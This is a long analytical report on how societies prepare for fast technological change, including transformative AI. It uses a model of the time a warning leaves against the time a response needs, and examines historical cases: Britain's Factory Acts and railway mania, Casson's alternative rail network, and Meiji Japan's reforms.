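# Preparing for rapid technological change against a deadline: how the time available is estimated, and what past transitions show about collective decisions

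## What it means to prepare in time, and how collective decisions are judged

Some technologies change a society faster than its laws, schools and governments usually change. Factories and railways did this in nineteenth-century Britain, and atomic weapons did it within a few years of the discovery of fission. Many researchers expect artificial intelligence to do the same, with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. This report calls AI with effects that large "transformative AI". Preparing for such a change means putting rules, skills, safeguards and agreements in place before its effects become hard to undo. Economists, sociologists and historians have studied how well people do this, and they repeatedly examine how much time people had and how they used it.

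Suppose a government hears that a new technology will probably eliminate a large share of existing jobs, though nobody can say in what year. A national retraining system would help, but it would take years to design, pass into law and staff. The government has to decide whether to start now.

### The window and the response time

Call the time between the first usable warning and the point after which preparing no longer helps the preparation window, W. The response time has three parts: R years to recognise the problem, D years to decide what to do, and I years to implement the decision. Preparation arrives in time only if

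W ≥ R + D + I

and the difference between the two sides is the slack. Suppose the government has a window of six years. It needs one year to accept the warning, two to pass a law and four to build the system. That makes seven, so the slack is minus one, and the retraining centres open a year too late to help. Nobody in this story has been lazy. Cryptographers planning the replacement of today's encryption use a comparison of the same kind, which they call Mosca's inequality.

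Economists were splitting delay into stages well before that. Milton Friedman, in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), argued that governments should let taxes and benefits respond automatically to a slump, because officials deciding case by case would act late. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a Brookings paper on the same dispute, quotes his three lags: from need to recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. Friedman noticed that planning ahead removes only some of the delay. A legislature that settles in advance which taxes it will change loses no time deciding, but officials must still print the forms, tell taxpayers and give everyone a chance to adjust. In the retraining example, a law agreed beforehand would cut D from two years to zero. The response would then take five years, and the slack would rise from minus one year to plus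 one.

Friedman also suspected that the measures quickest to adopt take the longest to work. A central bank can buy securities at once, but the effect on spending probably takes longest to appear. Public works are slow to start, but they employ people almost immediately once they begin. Friedman called much of this conjecture. A similar pattern is plausible in technology policy, where a ministry can publish guidelines in a month but may then wait years for firms to change what they do.

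Actual response times vary widely. The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the federal workplace safety agency took from 15 months to 19 years to develop and issue standards between 1981 and 2010, with an average of more than seven years. That roughly corresponds to D alone, since it leaves out the years before the agency took up a hazard and the time employers then needed to comply. Experts and officials attributed the delays to procedural requirements, shifting priorities and a demanding standard of judicial review. Some of the delay is presumably useful, since the procedures also give workers and employers a hearing.

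### Why the median date is a poor guide

So far W has been a known number, but in practice it almost never is. People have a range of possible dates, and anyone who works backwards from the median, the date with even odds on either side, and starts at the last moment it allows will be late half the time, whatever the shape of the forecast. Suppose the median is ten years away and the response takes seven. A planner who waits three years before starting will finish in year ten, when there is a one-in-two chance that the window has already closed.

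More generally, let F(t) be the probability that the window closes within t years. A response that starts after s years and takes T years arrives in time with probability 1 − F(s + T). The median fixes a single point on F, and the decision depends on the rest of the curve. Compare two forecasts that share the ten-year median:

- In the first, nearly all the probability lies between years eight and twelve. Starting today will almost certainly work, and so will starting next year.
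- In the second, the window has a 35 percent chance of closing within seven years and a 25 percent chance of staying open past twenty. Starting today succeeds with probability 65 percent, and starting in three years with probability 50 percent.

Under the second forecast each year of waiting costs about five percentage points. Whether to pay that depends on the stakes. If being late would cost a hundred times what a year's delay saves, then waiting a year saves 1 and loses 5 on average, and the planner should begin. If being late would cost only ten times as much, waiting saves 1 and loses 0.5, and holding off is reasonable. (The sum treats a half-finished preparation as worthless, which is too harsh for many measures. Half a retraining system still retrains some people.)

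In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers how to prepare for AI when a single forecaster's credible range can run from one year to several decades. Officials who hear that experts disagree may pick the date that suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it will probably clear only when the change arrives, and by then only the bluntest responses will remain. The wide range is also a reason to continue slow projects. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five, so the book will more likely than not be in time.

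### Cultural lag and the dilemma of control

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn named the gap between technical and institutional change "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture (machines, buildings, products) from adaptive culture (the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions). Material culture usually changes first. Ogburn proposed measuring the delay in years, by dating the change in material conditions and the later change in institutions.

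The fullest example was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk or been careless, or that a careless workmate was to blame. This was tolerable in an economy of farms and hand tools but worked badly once millions of people worked around heavy machinery. Ogburn judged from figures on railways, coal and industrial employment that the country needed compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870. Most of the industrial states did not have them until about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. Ogburn projected later accident rates backwards to estimate that there were about 300,000 deaths among men in industrial work between 1870 and 1910.

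Ignorance of the remedy can't explain this, because Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. Ogburn pointed to mundane obstacles, such as state legislatures that met only every second year. He also pointed to a division of interests, because workers suffered the accidents but representatives of the whole population had to change the law.

The method's weakness is its first date, the date when a law should have come into force. Unlike the date when the law did come into force, it can't be looked up. It is a judgement, and Ogburn conceded that such judgements were often matters of opinion. Cultural lag is also a somewhat optimistic idea, since the institutions do catch up. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the same pattern in pollution control, where millions of dirty cars reached the roads before regulators started cleaning them up. The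 article counts this as a success only if nature can recover. Where the harm is permanent, a lag of five years can be as damaging as a lag of fifty.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in 1980 why catching up tends to get harder. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, but these conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough to justify it. By the time the harm is plain, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the motor car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol (as retold in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*,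 1996). Now the effects are obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

In terms of slack, the dilemma is that waiting shortens R and D, because the problem becomes easier to recognise and agree on, but lengthens I, because the technology becomes more entrenched. In the extreme case, called lock-in, an early choice has become very difficult or impossible to reverse.

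Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake shows up quickly, does little damage and costs little to undo. The warning signs are long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, which Collingridge found in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases. Croy raises a good objection. Flexibility costs money, and how much of it to buy depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge thinks nobody can predict. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy adds that when time is very short, as in the search for a treatment for AIDS, a less flexible course may be the sensible one. His own position is milder than Collingridge's. He argues that ignorance comes in degrees, since people could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than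 about the petrol car in 1908, and that developers should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies have done well at regulating new technologies whose dangers work through familiar mechanisms, such as a new engine that emits gases chemists already understand. They have also done well with aviation and nuclear power, where a limited number of competent operators can build in several layers of safety. They have struggled with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with capabilities that are diffuse and loosely defined. AI looks more like the cases they have struggled with.

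### Judging a decision

In September 1854, during a cholera outbreak that killed about 500 people in ten days, the London physician John Snow urged the authorities to disable the Broad Street water pump. He had found that nearly all of the first 83 victims had drunk from it. The authorities took the handle off the pump the next day, although most experts believed that cholera travelled through the air and Robert Koch would not announce the discovery of the bacterium for another thirty years.

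The outbreak was already declining by then, so the fall in deaths afterwards is weak evidence that the decision was good. Better evidence is what Snow knew at the time and how much harm an error in either direction would have done. Removing the handle from a safe pump would have annoyed some residents, while leaving it on a contaminated one would have led to more deaths. Decision quality here means how well people used the information and options they had when they decided. Luck also affects how a decision turns out, whether it was good or reckless.

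Snow's story comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which contains fourteen case studies of hazards. The agency asked each contributor when the first credible warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what costs and benefits followed and for whom, and what later decision-makers could learn. It asked them to judge past decisions by the spirit of the times in which they were made. The asbestos case shows why the first two questions belong together. The factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that the dust was injurious, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. A shortage of time hardly explains a delay of a hundred years. In its conclusions, the agency distinguishes harms that nobody could have foreseen from "loud and late" warnings that people plainly ignored, and only the ignored warnings count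 against those in charge.

Inclusiveness is the extent to which those affected by a decision were informed, heard or given a vote, which are very different levels of involvement. It needs to be assessed separately from the quality of the decision, because a small closed group may decide well and a large open one badly. Collingridge wanted decisions to involve the people whom experts and large organisations usually leave out. But Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to tell in advance who will be affected, or how such people could gain real influence against stronger parties. They also report the complaint that public consultations stay at the margins while others make the main commitments elsewhere. Assessing a consultation therefore includes checking whether it could still have changed the result.

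Whether people could correct their errors is easier to establish, at least in part, because the record can show how soon someone noticed the mistake, what it took to reverse, and whether an alternative was still available.

All of these judgments depend on a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened under a different decision. Ogburn, for example, believed that earlier compensation laws would have saved lives. He could point out that fatal accidents in 1906 to 1910 were nearly twice as frequent, relative to population, in the United States as in Germany or in England and Wales, which had acted earlier. In a large sample of American iron and steel plants, the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, as the laws spread. Neither fact settles whether earlier laws would have saved lives, because the countries differed in other ways, as Ogburn acknowledged, and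 employers had their own reasons to avoid losing trained men. The German law of 1884 does establish that acting earlier was an option. Comparisons between places are usually much better evidence that an option existed than of how many lives it would have saved.

### The limits of historical evidence

Hindsight is the most familiar problem. Once the outcome is known, the warning that came true stands out from those that didn't. Asking writers to keep to the spirit of the times helps somewhat, but many of the European Environment Agency's contributors had taken part in the events they described. For example, Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on ozone-depleting chemicals, had discovered the ozone hole.

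Selection is probably a worse problem. All fourteen of the agency's cases are what it calls false negatives, hazards that authorities first took to be harmless. The agency also looked for needless precautions and invited industry representatives to supply examples. They pointed to an American publication with some 25, but after examining them did not think even the best half dozen strong enough to submit. The agency acknowledges this gap. Its collection can show how people come to ignore a warning but not how often a warning deserves attention, because the same fourteen cases would be there even if nine out of ten warnings had come to nothing. Famous cases in general have this defect, because people write little about changes that were handled quietly and well. Technological changes on the scale of industrialisation are also too few, and too unlike each other, for any statistical method to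 make the comparison reliable.

The choice of historical analogy can also determine the estimate of how much time is available. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest largely on different views of history and of how technology changes, and much less on technical facts. They recall the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 turned the doubling rate of coal extraction into a general "Law of Acceleration" and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Similarly, someone who takes the Industrial Revolution as the model for AI has already assumed decades in which to adjust, and someone who takes the atomic bomb has assumed a few years. History is a more reliable guide to how long institutions take to respond than to how much time they will have, because legislatures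 and agencies still work much as they did.

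## Factories and railways in Britain, 1780 to 1850

Britain industrialised first, so its politicians had no other country's experience to learn from. Factories spread over two generations, which gave Parliament ample time to deal with their effects on workers, though the workers had almost no say. Railways spread much faster, and Parliament decided much of the network's layout in a few sessions in the 1840s. A promoter who missed the annual deadline for submitting plans risked losing the route to a rival.

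### The Factory Acts

Doctors warned about factories as early as 1784, when they investigated an outbreak of fever at a cotton mill in Radcliffe, near Manchester, and recommended shorter hours for the children working there. The mill's owner, Robert Peel, later entered Parliament and introduced the first factory law in 1802. Parliament passed four more major factory Acts by 1847.

| Act | Main limits | Enforcement |
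|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills: 12 hours a day, no night work, some schooling | Unpaid visitors chosen by local magistrates |
| 1819 | Cotton mills: no children under 9; 12 hours a day for those under 16 | Magistrates, if someone complained |
| 1833 | Most textile mills: no children under 9; 9 hours a day for those under 13; 12 hours a day and no night work for those under 18 | Four salaried government inspectors |
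| 1844 | Children aged 8 to 12: six and a half hours a day; women: 12 hours; fencing around dangerous machinery | The inspectors, with wider powers |
| 1847 | Women and those aged 13 to 17: ten hours a day from 1848 | The inspectors |

The first two Acts had little effect. The visitors were often neighbours of the mill owners, and a worker who complained could lose the job. The 1833 Act worked better, but its four inspectors had roughly 3,000 mills to cover. England also had no civil register of births until 1837, so a surgeon had to certify that a child looked old enough to work. Some owners later got around the ten-hour day by working women and children in relays. This kept the mill open longer and made it very hard for an inspector to tell how long each person had worked, so Parliament had to amend the law in 1850.

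Forty-nine years passed between the doctors' report and the first inspectors. Recognising the problem took little of that time. Most of it went on deciding what to do, and then on finding out that rules changed very little without inspectors. A law passed in 1833 could still protect the children of 1833 as well as an earlier law would have, but a child who started work at nine in 1790 had needed protection within a few years.

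### Who had a say

Workers tried to influence what happened. Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, petitioned Parliament to enforce a Tudor law against a machine that threatened their trade. Parliament instead suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned organising for higher wages. From 1811, stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire, and then croppers and Lancashire weavers, broke machines at night in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The government sent about 12,000 troops against these Luddites, and Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812. The authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

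Few of these workers could vote. Before 1832, the electorate of England and Wales was around 400,000 men, and Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no members of Parliament of their own. The Reform Act of 1832 gave them seats and raised the electorate to about 650,000, or roughly one adult man in five. In the towns, a man generally had to occupy property worth £10 a year to vote, which shut out most factory workers. The Act also expressly limited the new franchise to men. The Chartists, a mass movement demanding the vote for all men, petitioned the Commons in 1839, 1842 and 1848, and failed each time.

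Many factory workers testified about their hours and injuries to a Commons committee in 1832, before the first effective Factory Act. Workers had far less influence over wages. Around 1820, Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers, whose earnings collapsed over the following decades as power looms spread. In 1835 a Commons committee supported regulating their pay, but the House declined.

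### Why wages lagged

In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (the wage adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. The rate of profit doubled. Wages began to grow in line with productivity after the middle of the nineteenth century. Handloom weavers were among the workers who did worst, which the averages don't show. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen adds that wage inequality increased between 1770 and 1840.

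In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the gains spread only once workers had more power. While workers were weak, many employers chose machines that replaced skilled adults with cheaper labour, often children. Wages rose later, they argue, because political reform and unions strengthened workers, and because newer technologies, including railways, created jobs.

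The timing is a serious problem for the political half of this thesis. Average wages began to grow around 1840, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions lacked secure legal status until 1871. Allen explains the wage growth without politics. New machinery raised the demand for capital, which raised profits that capitalists then reinvested. Once the stock of capital had caught up, wages could rise with output. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that fear of the Chartists influenced employers and ministers well before workers had the vote. That is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test.

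Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, questions whether employers took a growing share of income. Suppose a weaver's money wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves. The wage buys no more bread, but it is now worth twice as much cloth, which is the measure that matters to the employer. Crafts found that British wages, measured against the prices of what workers produced, grew at a similar rate to productivity, and that labour's share of national income changed little. Workers' purchasing power grew more slowly because the things they consumed became more expensive relative to the things they made. If Crafts is right, stronger unions would have had less surplus to claim than Acemoglu and Johnson suppose. Their thesis fits working hours better than wages, since mill owners kept children at work for 12 hours or more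 until Parliament stopped them.

### A board with ten weeks

Railways put a different kind of pressure on Parliament, because every new company needed its own Act, chiefly to get the power to take land from unwilling owners. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, was the first public line to use steam locomotives for both passengers and freight. By 1844 Britain had a little over 2,000 miles of track, the early lines were paying good dividends, and investors wanted more lines.

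Parliament tried to prepare with the Railway Regulation Act of 1844, which required new lines to run at least one cheap train a day with covered third-class carriages and gave the government an option to buy the lines after 21 years. William Gladstone, the minister responsible, had wanted to go further. His aims included eventual state ownership, but the opposition was too strong, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (2016). A Commons committee also recommended that a government board examine every scheme before Parliament considered it. The railway department of the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, took on this job, and the Earl of Dalhousie and four colleagues there would report on the merits of rival lines.

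The department could advise but not decide, and the Commons told it to leave private interests alone. It also worked in private, and in February 1845 Dalhousie defended it against charges of secrecy and favouritism, according to Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates. Papers on each scheme went from member to member in a locked box, and Dalhousie wore the master key around his neck. The editor of the official gazette received each decision so close to four o'clock that nobody could reach the Stock Exchange with it before it closed. Companies could state their case in person but usually had to put later objections in writing. Dalhousie said that if the department had granted every request for another interview, ten departments with ten times as long could not have finished the work. Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, replied that companies were being judged behind their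 backs, and predicted that Parliament would follow the reports exactly.

A week later, Lord Monteagle complained that nobody could have weighed the merits of so many cases in the time available. Dalhousie partly conceded the point in his answer, also in Hansard. Promoters proposed to bring 240 bills before Parliament. The department could not decide anything before 13 December, because two or three competing schemes arrived for each one it considered, and that left only ten weeks before Monteagle spoke. Dalhousie asked the Lords to read the reports and judge them by their quality. This was fair, though a report can read well and still miss what a longer inquiry would have found.

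By July Dalhousie had told the Lords that the department would no longer report on the merits of railway schemes, citing the feeling that Parliament had shown during the session. The Commons had mostly followed the department's advice. Of 151 schemes on which both had decided, Dalhousie counted 123 decisions confirmed and 15 not, according to Hansard, which leaves 13 unaccounted for. Brougham had been largely right about the department's influence, which many members disliked. Refusing open hearings had saved the department time but had also given every disappointed promoter a grievance, and the department had few defenders when the government withdrew its main function.

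### The rush of 1845 and its results

Parliament required railway promoters who wanted a hearing in its 1846 session to deposit their plans by 30 November 1845, a Sunday. Surveyors worked through the night, printers brought in lithographers from Belgium, and established railways refused to carry their competitors' plans. One group of promoters is said to have used a hearse to get its documents onto a rival's train. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wrote to the mathematician Charles Babbage that "all the world is mad". *The development of the railway network in Britain 1825-1911*, by Shaw-Taylor and You, gives this account and also quotes a historian's description of promoters settling enormous questions "against the clock".

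The deadline was an administrative date that Parliament could have moved. But a company that waited a year to survey the ground properly risked losing the territory permanently, because a competitor might get an Act for it first. Thousands of people could therefore have good reason to join the rush even if they saw that it was foolish.

More than 700 railway bills reached Parliament in 1846, and officials had to put up temporary wooden committee rooms, according to the UK Parliament's *Fire and steam*. Odlyzko counts 272 railway Acts from 558 schemes that year (other histories give 263 Acts), compared with 121 from 249 in 1845. Parliament approved about 49 percent of schemes in both years, and he notes that losing the department's advice hardly affected how strict it was. But the country's savings and its demand for travel had not doubled in a year, so Parliament lowered its standards by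 approving the same proportion of twice as many schemes.

The table shows the railway mileage that Parliament authorised alongside the industry's results. The mileage comes from *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. The results come from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Annual revenue per mile |
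|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 810 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,816 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,540 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,295 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 373 | 5,127 | £2,560 |
| 1849 | 16 | 5,996 | £2,100 |
| 1850 | 7 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847, nearly half of it in 1846. Companies left more than a third of that mileage unbuilt. Investors had usually paid only 10 percent of the price of a share at first, and many didn't have the rest when the companies called for it.

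Even the lines that opened disappointed their owners. Between 1845 and 1850, total revenue rose by more than half, but the mileage in service rose much faster, so revenue per mile fell by 40 percent. Promoters had typically promised to build lines for £20,000 a mile and earn £2,000 per mile each year. The new lines actually cost 50 to 100 percent more and earned roughly £1,000 to £1,500. One company, the East Anglian, spent slightly more than twice its estimate per mile and in 1855 was still earning only about two-thirds of the revenue it had forecast. An index of railway shares fell by 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Odlyzko thinks honest overoptimism about costs and traffic contributed much more to these results than fraud, which the public blamed at the time.

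### Casson's alternative network

A railway line can ruin its shareholders and still be useful to everyone else, so investors' losses don't settle whether Britain got a bad railway system. In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), the economist Mark Casson assessed the system by designing a better one. He concluded that 13,000 miles of railway could have provided a service equivalent to that of the roughly 20,000 miles Britain had by 1914. Construction would have cost about 25 percent less, a smaller saving than in mileage because some places would have needed larger facilities. Railway investment had by then added up to about 60 percent of a year's national income, so the saving would have been worth around 15 percent of a year's income.

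In *The evolution of the British railway network, 1825-1914*, an earlier paper on the project, Casson describes using more than 2,000 sets of plans that promoters had deposited, including plans for lines that nobody built. Ortúñez Goicolea, who reviewed the book, explains how Casson designed the network. It had to serve towns above a minimum size, which differed for 1831 and 1914. Casson took train speeds from the 1911 timetable and allowed passengers at least five minutes to change trains. He then laid out the routes using nine rules of thumb, which drew partly on Steiner geometry, the mathematics of joining points with the shortest total length of line.

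An example shows how such a large saving is possible. Suppose three towns are each 100 miles from the other two. Joining every pair directly takes 300 miles of track. Connecting them through a junction in the middle takes only 173 miles, but lengthens each journey from 100 miles to about 115. Passengers spend more time travelling, especially if they have to change trains, but the country builds 42 percent less railway.

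Companies competing for territory had little reason to build like this. Casson found duplicated main lines, junctions in poor places, too many dead-end branches and too few cross-country routes, including routes around London. He also found that many lines the companies never built would have been more useful than many they did build. Casson (2021) points out in *Public service or private profit?* that companies kept almost all the track open, and that the costs of maintaining it and staffing the stations depended more on its length than on the number of trains, so the excess mileage added to costs every year.

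Casson puts much of the blame on Parliament. In his view, it had a clear opportunity to coordinate the network just before the boom peaked, but did not take it because members wanted to promote their own constituencies at the expense of neighbouring ones. A stronger railway department in 1845 would have avoided most of the waste.

### Odlyzko's reply

The University of Reading's *Campus author* (2009), which announced Casson's book, describes its alternative network as the most efficient that Britain could have built "given what was known at the time". Odlyzko accepts the network but disputes the claim about what was known. He argues that almost nobody in 1845 knew the facts the network depends on, and that most people confidently believed the opposite.

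Most railway traffic was local, but one false belief was that railways mainly existed to connect large cities. This implied that the best line was a "direct line", as straight as possible between two cities even if it missed the towns in between. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway told Parliament in 1836 to expect an average passenger journey of 31 miles, but in the first half of 1843 the average was 14. Errors of about this size were common. Sir Robert Peel, son of the mill owner and prime minister when the boom began, compared direct lines to Roman roads. *The Times* warned at the end of 1844 that such lines would neglect intermediate traffic, but within a year it was complaining that Britain had too few of them.

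People also misjudged growth, expecting traffic on a new line to build up for a year or two, perhaps three, and then stay level. Odlyzko found no prospectus before 1850 that forecast continuing growth. In 1849, *The Times* predicted that traffic would nearly double by 1875, and a leading financial analyst called such estimates "visionary". Railway revenues had doubled by 1857. Casson's network fits the traffic of 1914, which planners in 1845 had no means of estimating. They also did not expect to need a smaller system, because the general view was that Britain would eventually have between 20,000 and 30,000 miles of railway. A planner who followed that view might have built more than the companies did.

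Casson also had a gravity model for estimating demand, which the planners lacked. In this model, traffic between two towns rises with their populations and falls with the distance between them. A Belgian engineer, Henri-Guillaume Desart, had discovered the pattern, but few British observers knew of it until mid-1846, after most of the damage was done. Even then it did little good. The *Morning Chronicle*, a London daily, misreported the finding, telling readers that English traffic behaved in the opposite way.

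Odlyzko therefore thinks that stronger central planning in the 1840s would probably have made the network even less efficient. He cites the engineer John Hawkshaw, who told a meeting of civil engineers in 1852 that government would have imposed "rigid unbending straight lines" and deprived many towns of a service. Brunel and most of the other leading railway engineers took part in the discussion, and none is recorded as objecting.

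Part of this reply is convincing. The department could not have built Casson's network, because it could judge only the schemes that promoters brought to it, it had no railway engineers on its staff, and companies had already fixed several main routes. It also could not have foreseen 1914. The further claim, that planners would have done worse than the market, is less well supported. Silence at a meeting of engineers, many of whom worked for private companies, is weak evidence. The department did support one prominent direct line, but *The Times* attacked the department in November 1845 for preferring existing railways, with many branches and as few trunk lines as possible. That preference is much closer to Casson's design than to Peel's Roman road. Odlyzko may be right, but is guessing about politics, when he expects that Parliament or public opinion would have pushed a more powerful department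 towards direct lines.

### Time, coordination and knowledge

The two accounts describe different failures, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Casson shows that separate companies, each acting sensibly for itself, built several thousand more miles of railway than the country needed. Better coordination could have prevented some of that even with the beliefs of 1845, since nobody needed a gravity model to see that two companies were proposing nearly the same line. But when most people share a false belief, a central plan can spread the error further than competing companies would, because it leaves less room for the few who disagree. Hawkshaw had recognised the importance of local traffic by 1838, in a report on Brunel's Great Western Railway, but the company's directors and shareholders rejected his view, as a national planner probably would have.

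Planning a network in advance was possible. Belgium designed its first network as a whole, and had 345 miles of state railway by the early 1840s. For Ireland, a royal commission with two experienced engineers spent almost two years in the late 1830s on a report of more than 700 pages, while Dalhousie's department had ten weeks for 240 schemes. When Odlyzko wrote, nobody had done a study of either country like Casson's of Britain, so it is unclear whether those plans led to more efficient networks.

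More time would have helped Dalhousie's department compare rival routes and catch bad cost estimates. It wouldn't by itself have corrected the belief in direct lines, which grew stronger during 1845 as people had longer to think about it. That belief weakened mostly through experience, and by the early 1850s, after the boom had collapsed, observers widely recognised direct lines as expensive mistakes. A complete pause in building would have delayed some of the evidence against them.

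Much of this information could have been obtained for less money, however. The existing 2,000 miles of railway carried millions of passengers, and the figures for the Manchester and Leeds had been published by 1845. Parliament could have authorised a few hundred miles a year and required companies to report how far their passengers travelled before it approved the next batch. Approving lines in batches would also have made errors easier to correct, as Collingridge later recommended, although impatient investors would have hated it. Odlyzko thinks people could have learned enough to avoid the mistake by collecting more information, but almost none of them realised there was anything to check.

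## Governments that set their own deadlines: Meiji Japan and China's Great Leap Forward

Japan and China industrialised after Britain, so their governments had an example to copy. Both also feared what stronger countries might do to them if they fell further behind, so they hurried. Japan's leaders promised in 1881 to open a parliament by 1890, and did. China's leaders announced in 1957 that they would overtake Britain within 15 years, and soon shortened the deadline to two or three years. At least 16 million people died in the famine that followed.

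Both governments chose these dates themselves, without knowing how much time they had to prepare. No foreign power would have acted on the day either government missed a target.

### Japan studies abroad

In 1853, American warships entered the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun, Japan's military ruler, signed commercial treaties with five Western powers in 1858. The treaties limited Japan's tariffs and let foreigners answer to their own consuls instead of Japanese courts. In 1868, samurai (hereditary warriors) from a few large domains overthrew the shogunate in the name of the young Emperor Meiji.

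The new rulers issued the Charter Oath that spring. It promised that Japan would seek knowledge throughout the world and that "all matters shall be decided by public discussion" (translation from The World and Japan Database's *The Charter Oath*). The promise of discussion was narrower than it sounds, because the drafts described government by a committee of domain lords, according to SamuraiWiki's *Charter Oath*.

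The treaties came up for revision in mid-1872. Japan badly wanted better terms, but the emperor wrote to foreign rulers that Japan would study their institutions first and revise the treaties later. The Iwakura Mission carried the letter, which is reprinted in *Meiji Japan Through Contemporary Sources*, and took several of the government's most powerful men around the United States and Europe from late 1871 to September 1873. Japan did not get substantially better treaties until the 1890s. Letting the date pass was still probably wise, because in 1872 Japan had few of the courts and legal codes that Western governments demanded in return for better terms.

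The ministers who stayed at home had agreed to hold back new reforms until the mission returned, apart from measures to unify the country's administration. They introduced compulsory schooling, conscription and a new land tax anyway. According to JACAR's *Explanatory Column*, a history published by Japan's official archive of Asian records, they called their 1873 reorganisation of the government "embellishment" to keep within the agreement. They also decided to send the general Saigo Takamori to Korea, which could easily have led to war. The returning envoys got the plan postponed that October, and Saigo and his allies resigned. Japan still sent troops to Taiwan in 1874 and clashed with Korea in 1875.

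### Who paid and who resisted

Farmers paid for most of the reforms. The land tax of 1873 replaced varied local dues with a single national tax of 3 percent of the land's value, whatever the harvest. Farmers received legal title to their land, but roughly a third of farm income typically went to taxes, according to Japan Society's *Land Tax Reform Law of 1873*. The law stated that "rapid success is not necessarily required" and let each district switch when its survey was ready. Officials took until about 1880 to finish. The law also promised to lower the rate to 1 percent as other taxes brought in money, but it gave no date, and the government never lowered the rate that far.

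In May 1873, peasants in the province of Mimasaka revolted for six days. Official announcements had called conscription a "blood tax", and a rumour spread that men in white were coming to drain people's blood. The rioters wrecked government property but mostly spared officials. They killed 24 people, 18 of whom belonged to a hereditary outcaste group that the government had declared equal to commoners two years earlier. Howell, in *Making Sense of Senseless Violence in Early Meiji Japan*, concludes from the confessions that the killers resented their neighbours' new status. The courts had 15 men beheaded. The reform that freed the outcastes had also exposed them to attack, and the government had done too little to protect them.

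Samurai lost their monopoly on military service, and in 1876 the government converted their hereditary stipends into bonds. In 1877 the new conscript army defeated a large samurai rebellion led by Saigo. Niwa's *The Reform of the Land Tax and the Government Programme* treats these changes and the land tax as parts of one project to dismantle feudal landholding, which had to happen before modern industry could grow quickly.

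The government revised much of what it tried:

| Policy | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Land tax | 3 percent of land value | 2.5 percent from 1877, after rural revolts |
| Conscription | Broad exemptions, which covered about nine in ten eligible men in 1879 | Fewer exemptions in the 1880s |
| Industry | Factories that the state built and ran | Rules for selling them from 1880 |
| Constitution | An official draft in 1880 | A new constitution in 1889, after further study in Europe |

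### A parliament by 1890

Campaigners had demanded an elected parliament since 1874. In 1881 a minister, Okuma Shigenobu, proposed introducing one almost immediately. His colleagues forced him out and at the same time promised a parliament for 1890. Officials would draft the plan and the emperor would decide on it, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Imperial Rescript on Establishment of the National Diet*. Ito Hirobumi, who had travelled with the Iwakura Mission, then spent more than a year consulting legal scholars in Europe, according to *Exploring Japanese History*.

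Voters elected the first lower house on 1 July 1890. Only about 1 percent of the population could vote, according to the National Diet Library's *Selection of Members of the House of Representatives*, because the law limited the vote to men who paid at least 15 yen a year in tax. All adult men gained the vote in 1925, and women in 1945. The prime minister had told provincial governors in 1889 that his government would stand above political parties. Only the emperor could propose amendments to the constitution, and nobody amended it until after the Second World War. The leaders had met their deadline, but most Japanese had no part in designing the new institution and could not easily change it, which is a fairly clear case of lock-in.

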